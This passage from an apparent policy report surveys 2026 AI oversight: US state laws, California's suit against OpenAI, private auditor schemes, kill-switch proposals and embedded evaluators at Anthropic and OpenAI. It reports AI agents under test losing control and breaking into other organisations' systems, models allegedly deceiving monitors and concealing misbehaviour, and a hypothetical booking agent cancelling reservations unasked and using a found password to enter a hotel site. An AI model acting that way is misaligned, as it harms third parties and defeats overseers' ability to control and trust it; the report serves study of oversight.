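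The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into AI developers. It can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, but it can usually fine them only for breaking an existing order or a specific rule, so a first offence may cost a company little. The US government has more direct power over exports, and has used it to control which foreign bodies may examine American models. This has made oversight outside the US harder.

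States have gone further than the federal government. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. The law, passed in 2025, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Fines for the largest developers can reach $1 million per violation.

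New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither deadline would have shortened the delays of 2026 by much, because most of them came before the developers knew about the break-ins. SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts too, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it.

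California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned instead to laws that have nothing to do with AI in particular. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out the two claims:

- OpenAI allegedly broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.
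- OpenAI's unsafe development and testing allegedly amount to a public nuisance, because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs their social value.

Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, the figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive their monitors, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

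OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has made extensive and transparent efforts to address the problem and that the suit singles it out over something every major AI lab has found. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) supports his point about other companies, reporting that Anthropic had similar break-ins and that Google confirmed its own in September. But break-ins at other companies do not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

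The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of that size. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting every person misled. Either way, the injunctions may matter more. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure test environments in place. If Bonta wins, a judge would set conditions for AI testing in the state where much of the industry is based, although only for one company.

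### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of existing law can point out that it already applies, while the EU's purpose-built duties for high-risk systems do not start to apply until December 2027. Under consumer law, a regulator can decide whether a customer was misled or overcharged without deciding whether the software counts as an agent. Industry regulators also know the activities that agents are taking over, which a general AI regulator would have to learn. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, told a parliamentary committee in October that his priority was to make full use of the powers he had. Companies in the DRCF's workshops similarly asked for duties that depend on what a system does and how much autonomy it has.

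The case for a dedicated regulator starts with the limits of existing law, which mostly acts after harm has occurred, and mostly against the company that deals with the customer, even though that company may not have been able to prevent the harm. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* points out that organisations responsible for personal data may have no real control over what an agent collects as it works. An agent being tested inside a developer has no customers or deployer, so laws that depend on either barely apply to it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI bill. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported that even the UK regulators acknowledged in April that agents were creating problems faster than existing oversight could deal with them.

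The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because they tend to have different companies in mind. Whether a deployer's duties are enough depends on whether it can in turn put pressure on the companies that built the agent and trained the model. The DRCF calls the difficulty of assigning blame among the companies involved the "many hands problem", according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*.

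### One agent, three companies

Suppose a Californian developer trains a model, an Irish company builds a booking agent on it, and a British airline uses the agent to serve customers in Britain and France. After the developer updates the model, the agent begins to cancel reservations without asking. A few days later, a Spanish hotel's website blocks the agent from some room rates, and the agent gets in with a password it found online.

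Existing law deals reasonably well with the cancellations. The CMA can investigate the airline, order it to stop and fine it, and the airline cannot blame the agent. French customers may also have claims under their own consumer law. The airline would have good reason to switch the agent off at once.

Finding the cause is harder. The airline may hold only part of the trace, with the rest on the Irish company's servers, and neither company can examine the model in depth. The airline's access to the missing records depends largely on its contract. The Legal 500 advises businesses to specify which records each party can see, which updates need prior approval and who can suspend a feature. An airline with little bargaining power may get none of these terms, and a regulator that begins its investigation with the airline will then have an incomplete record.

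In the EU, the AI Office could demand documents about the model and evaluate it, while an Irish authority supervised the agent. The AI Office might test the model and find nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when the model works with the airline's tools and instructions. The agent isn't high-risk, so the EU AI Act would not have required the builder to make it keep logs.

The hotel break-in exposes a larger gap. The hotel is not a customer of any of the three companies, and hacking offences generally require a person who intended the intrusion. Pandit said in The New Indian Express that "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible when an agent hacks a website after its provider has sold the agent. The EU has shelved the AI liability rules that would have made liability claims easier. Because nobody was hurt, California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the incident.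 Bonta could try the arguments he is using against OpenAI, but he would have to connect the developer's conduct to harm in California.

A dedicated British regulator would not solve all of this, since the developer would still be in California and the builder in Ireland. But it could require companies to keep complete traces, give them to investigators and report break-ins that injure nobody as conditions of access to the British market. Because the CMA and the ICO can pursue the airline without such rules, the case for new powers is stronger for model developers and agent builders, especially during testing. Those powers would work much better if authorities in different countries could share the records they obtain.

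The powers of the main authorities compare as follows.

| Authority | Demand information | Test or inspect | Order a stop | Fine | Action on agents so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for models and some agents | Yes | Can evaluate models | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| EU national authorities, for other agents | Yes | Can examine documents and, in some cases, source code of high-risk systems | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for most breaches | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
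| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | Tests models before release |
| UK CMA | Yes | Can inspect business records | Yes | Up to 10% of turnover | Changes to Meta's terms for Muse |
| UK ICO | Yes | Can audit data handling | Yes, for personal data | Up to 4% of turnover or £17.5 million | Enquiries with three developers and the AI Security Institute |
| UK FCA | Yes, from regulated firms | Can commission an expert review | Can restrict a firm's permissions | No fixed limit | Statement on personal agents |
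| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | Voluntary testing of models |
| US FTC | Yes | Can examine records | Yes, by order or through a court | Mainly for breaking an order or rule | Probe of AI developers |
| California attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Can examine records | Through a court | Through a court: $2,500 per violation, or up to $1 million under SB 53 | Suit against OpenAI |

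## Can licensed private auditors do the checking?

Public authorities can hand part of the checking to private firms, as they do with company accounts. This is appealing when public testers have few staff or need developers' consent. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that rely on private auditors, and Virginia ordered a study of the approach. These laws deal mainly with who may work as an auditor and whether a company has followed its own safety plan. None of them obliges a company to let an outsider test how its agents behave.

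### How the model works

1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, for example that agents must not charge customers without their consent. It leaves the technical detail to others.
2. It licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with relevant expertise, which turn those outcomes into criteria and tests.
3. A company submits its system to an IVO. It may do so voluntarily, in return for a seal of approval or some protection in court, or because the law requires it.
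4. The government supervises the IVOs. A system that stops meeting the criteria can lose its certificate, and an IVO that loses its independence or fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence.

In principle, elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists work out how to measure it and revise the tests faster than a legislature could. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, says this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. The policy analyst Keller Scholl calls that hope fanciful in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He points out that vaccines are safe, but the evidence has not kept them out of politics.

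Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this model, called "regulatory markets", in 2023. Fathom promotes a similar scheme built around IVOs. According to Scholl, the two schemes differ on penalties. Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer and keep it as a client, whereas an IVO in Fathom's scheme can do little except drop the developer and lose the income. An IVO that found a moderate fault would then have to choose between a mild response and losing a customer.

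Scholl is a critic of the whole approach, but Fathom's own description is consistent with his account. According to Fathom's *Virginia becomes the first state to advance the Independent Verification Organization* (2026), companies volunteer for verification, and those that pass earn a seal of approval and evidence they can use in court. Fathom does not mention fines.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named Fathom as SB 813's sponsor in its analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

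Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as IVOs. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must consider how well they can assess the risks of an AI system or model "in operation", so an IVO could examine an agent's behaviour. An IVO may charge the company it examines market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and doubts about competence.

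SB 813 enacts only part of the model. It sets no outcome that an AI system must achieve, and it expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include any findings about AI systems.

The reward for volunteering also shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. Under one earlier version, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model held a certificate when someone was hurt, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final text, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could presumably also count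 against a company, for instance if it ignored a fault the auditor had reported. Dropping the presumption protects victims from the effects of a lenient certificate, but it gives developers less reason to seek certification.

AB 1405 binds auditors and does not require anyone to commission an audit. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. An applicant supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and an operating procedure that names the standards it applies. There is no examination to pass, although each audit team must have the skills the job requires. The law also sets rules on independence:

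- The auditor must have no financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit a system or control that it helped to design or operate.
- It may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature removed that rule.

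The auditor gives its signed report to the company. In it, the auditor must describe any material gaps in the access it received and state whether the company followed the internal safety standards within the audit's scope. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years but need not publish the report or send it to the state. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can largely follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

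A covered audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that an airline has a procedure for approving refunds but never observe its booking agent handling one. A firm that instead tests the agent against the airline's own refund policy might not have to register, because state law does not require that policy.

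### The "kill switch" report

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up the implementation of both laws. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered auditing still starts in 2029.

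The order also told state officials to consult outside experts on four possible changes to the law, listed in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models might have to accept an IVO on their premises, have an IVO verify their safety filings, build an emergency shutoff that an IVO regularly tests, and report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model. The order did not require a shutoff. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

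The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. Hadfield was one of its four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that the state would set baseline standards for large developers. Licensed IVOs would turn these into testing procedures, assess the models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. This would restore the compulsory standards and examinations that SB 813 left out. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, so the proposal would cover whether companies' controls work as well as how models behave.

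State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger has passed. These limits matter for ordinary agents because many of them share a few models, so an order to halt one model could also stop the booking agents of every airline that uses it.

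According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, although a deadline doesn't help while the developer is unaware of the incident.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and they cover only catastrophic risk. State law defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. An AI booking agent that strands a few hundred passengers falls far below that threshold. The report argues that once the state has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to have models examined for other harms. That is plausible for the rules on independence but less so for the tests, because checking whether an agent follows a refund policy takes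 different expertise from testing for cyberweapon risks.

### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, the largest developers must undergo an audit every year from 2028. The auditor examines whether the company followed its safety plan. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

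James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, ask who will carry out these audits. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence and share no financial interest with the developer, but needs no licence. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a written plan but would have to work out how to apply that method to advanced models. Specialised laboratories understand the models but test them rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis run AIQA Global, a company that sells AI assurance, so they stand to gain from a shortage of qualified auditors.

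The events of 2026 show how much such an audit might miss. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff needed a reason to stop a test. An auditor would have found a breach of the company's safety plan only if the plan had promised something stricter. The audit could also have come at the wrong time. The first attempted break-in at OpenAI's package server was on 8 May, and the attack began 64 days later, on 11 July. A single audit on a random day of the year would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of falling between the two.

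Virginia's legislation is the most limited. SB 384 and HB 797 direct a legislative commission to evaluate whether to develop an IVO framework, but they do not require anyone to be examined. They passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Fathom fairly describes them as the first state legislation to advance the IVO model.

| Measure | Status | Must a company be examined? | Behaviour or controls? |
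|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | IVO criteria due by 1 May 2027 | No | Can include behaviour |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | No | Controls |
| California's November 2026 report | Needs legislation | Yes, if it develops the most advanced models | Both |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Yes, the largest developers, every year | Controls, against the company's own plan |
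| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | Study | No | Undecided |

### How much confidence an audit can give

Two auditors with the same licence may see very different amounts of a company's work. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make that difference visible. At Level 1, outsiders run limited tests with restricted access to the model. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes this as roughly the current state. Level 4, the highest, is "treaty-grade" assurance, which would be robust enough to support agreements between countries.

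A clean result at Level 1 means the testers found no serious problem in the part they could examine. It provides little evidence about what the developer kept back. Rival governments would need much more before they relied on an audit, because each would have to assume the other might try to deceive the auditor.

Neither of California's new laws sets a minimum level of access. AB 1405 makes auditors disclose material gaps, but only the company that withheld the access is guaranteed to see that disclosure. The November report would require developers to give IVOs sufficient access, but legislators would still have to define "sufficient".

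### The insurers' route

Audits can also spread without a law. Brundage expects large business customers to demand them before buying AI for critical work, and insurers to demand them before covering companies that build AI or rely heavily on it. Because insurers pay when something goes wrong, they have good reason to want accurate audits. The Malackowskis point to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were burning down buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe.

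The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying something similar for agents. It has a standard, AIUC-1, and a commercial interest in its adoption, since its business is insuring AI agents. In AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the company works through a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The assessment has several parts:

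- The operator shows how it has restricted the agent to approved tools and limited the rate or value of transactions. It also supplies records of the agent's tool calls and, if it has chosen this extra control, evidence that a person approves sensitive actions.
- An independent tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its role.
- The assessor's report records the criteria, the faults found, the repairs and repeat tests, and the risk that remains. The operator then decides whether that risk is acceptable.

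This comes closer than anything in the state laws to what an airline needs to know about its booking agent. It covers the controls and behaviour of the agent as installed, with its tools and permissions. Like Brundage and colleagues, AIUC considers testing the model alone insufficient and wants a new assessment after any material change.

The example shows what the standard requires, but it isn't evidence that companies that meet it have fewer incidents. AIUC has also funded AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote independent audits. His confidence in insurers may be well founded, but it should not count as an independent endorsement of AIUC's approach.

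Insurers also have a reason to prevent only the losses they would have to pay for. If a policy covers the airline for up to $10 million, the insurer gains nothing from preventing the part of a loss above that sum. It might not have to pay for damage to a hotel whose website the agent broke into, either. An insurer that finds a risk too high can raise the premium or exclude the risk, which protects the insurer without making the agent any safer.

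### When the client chooses and pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. If an agency's staff doubted that a package deserved the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government recognition, as IVOs would. Scholl argues that the agencies had no commercial reason to be stricter, because that would have lost them market share immediately, while the penalty for leniency came years later and never threatened their survival.

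AI auditors already work under a milder form of this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, that they are careful because they want companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators still contradicted OpenAI about the agents' motive, so dependence does not always produce a friendly report. However, OpenAI had invited them and could choose someone else next time.

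Customers may not push for strict checks. People who buy a building usually want strict fire codes, since they could lose the building. But Scholl suspects that some buyers of AI would prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm might fall on others.

SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of another contract. The November report asks California to consider having the state assign auditors, so that developers could no longer reward leniency with more work. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. But he also argues that IVOs in open competition would do the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible, and if he is right, little would be lost by assigning them. The state would still need several qualified auditors to choose from and some way to reward good work,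 perhaps by giving more assignments to auditors whose findings hold up.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Developers would not pay their evaluators directly, but if they could still choose them, lenient evaluators would still get more work. A fund would therefore work best if evaluators were also assigned to developers. The November report proposes a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, and the developer would still pay the auditor.

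Threatening to revoke an auditor's licence works only if the government is willing to do it. Arthur Andersen collapsed when its clients left after the Enron scandal, and Scholl says that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. A state with only a few competent AI auditors would face the same dilemma from the start. Smaller penalties, such as a temporary ban on new clients, might be more credible because officials could impose them without permanently reducing the number of auditors.

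Making auditors liable for part of the harm they should have foreseen would give them a reason to check more carefully, whoever pays their fee. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives people harmed by an agent a new claim against the auditor who passed it. Such a rule might leave the work to a few big firms, since a small non-profit evaluator could not pay for the damage from a large cyberattack.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter proposing an approach that relies more on openness. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and they want companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If one evaluator overlooked an obvious fault, another group might then report it within weeks. Leniency was profitable for the rating agencies partly because their mistakes took years to come to light, and faster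 detection would remove that condition.

People also disagree about whether the law should require audits. Bauer-Kahan believes that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run only to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Illinois should provide the first American evidence in 2028, when developers will still hire their own auditors.

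## What can evaluators working inside AI companies see and publish?

Compulsory audits in Illinois are still more than a year away, but Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. These evaluators can examine unreleased models, training records and monitoring data. They can generally publish their conclusions, but the company can often remove much of the supporting evidence.

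### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to admit them too and give them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That phrase is vague, because a company's employees do not all have the same access.

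On 29 September President Trump and executives from six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
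2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets faults fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, and sees that the company acts on them.

The Accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord fits on one page and that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The first layer includes a rule about how models behave, but the outside evaluator only has to check whether the company's controls work. The evaluator's report goes to the board committee, and Business Standard mentions no duty to publish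 it. A company might therefore be able to keep its promise without publishing the assessment.

The companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. The two sides were bound to clash because the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains its models, can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

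### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators on 15 October. At the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates one narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, works at this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and so far only METR has it.

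Six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see the six staff members' work.

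METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic says an evaluator of advanced models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. SecureBio lacks that freedom, because Anthropic can block publication. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. It is also working on a partnership with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

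### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what each assessment needs, the four organisations may get access to source code, data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and may talk with staff.

Apollo, which studies whether models deceive the people who control them, has published its terms in some detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and test four claims:

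- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and that the work covers only agreed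 models and periods.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute, and its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests to see what they miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

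| Evaluator and company | Scope | Access to records and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to that question | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second tier at Anthropic | Wider than the first tier | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; evaluator can challenge redactions |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Risks, incidents and practices | Similar to risk staff; employees can talk freely outside three excluded subjects | No veto; redactions in predefined categories, which METR can challenge |
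| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models and data; approved employees only | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence and must confirm some staff statements |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run; a test of monitoring is planned | Saved models and monitoring records from that run | Report planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | As the assessment requires | Report planned |
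| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models in training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

These projects study models in training, under test or in use inside the developer, so none of them examines how a customer's agent, such as the airline's booking agent, behaves with its own tools and permissions. They are still valuable because the break-ins of 2026 began in developers' own tests, where regulators' powers are weakest.

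### Is this "employee-like access"?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors "have very narrow scopes to their access". She said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Mowshowitz approves of the four organisations but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its White House Accord commitments and did not mention the much stronger pledge.

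OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, the company also says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

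These replies answer only part of the criticism. Before the Hugging Face attack, on-call staff saw warning signs that the responsible leaders missed, and an evaluator who spoke only to people OpenAI had selected might have missed them too. The right to ask for more interviews mainly helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company finding out. That employee may be the only one who knows what the evaluator should examine.

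Anthropic's terms on access to staff are clearly closer to what Altman promised than OpenAI's are. Both companies have some reason for caution, since an evaluator may move between rivals, but Anthropic still lets most conversations take place without approval.

### What earlier access produced

Outside evaluation used to be much more informal. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that companies had given it some non-public access and free computing credits, but that it did not yet have formal arrangements guaranteeing access. Its recent work shows how much an outside group can learn and publish under different terms.

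METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR published the report in May. It noted some redactions in the text and said that the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, so readers knew roughly how much they were missing.

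METR also reviews risk reports that the companies write about themselves. In a February report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. In its review of 8 May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this argument, though the conclusion might still have been correct. METR then reviewed planned changes and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version, so the criticism appears to have had some effect.

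METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the private evidence METR used: five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outside critic with only the public report could have found gaps in the argument, but could not have known whether the removed passages filled them.

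Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of an earlier report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) then judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Such a review gives the public some assurance that a company has not used confidentiality to hide bad news, even though they cannot read the redacted passages.

OpenAI's early arrangements were more restrictive. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several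 weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed these in its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

The pilot produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to reveal that it had. This put them in a worse position than Apollo, because readers of the summary could not tell whether anything was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

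### Trusting the assessor or checking the evidence

METR's largest study so far shows that a company can give an evaluator extensive access while the public sees very little. From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

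Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

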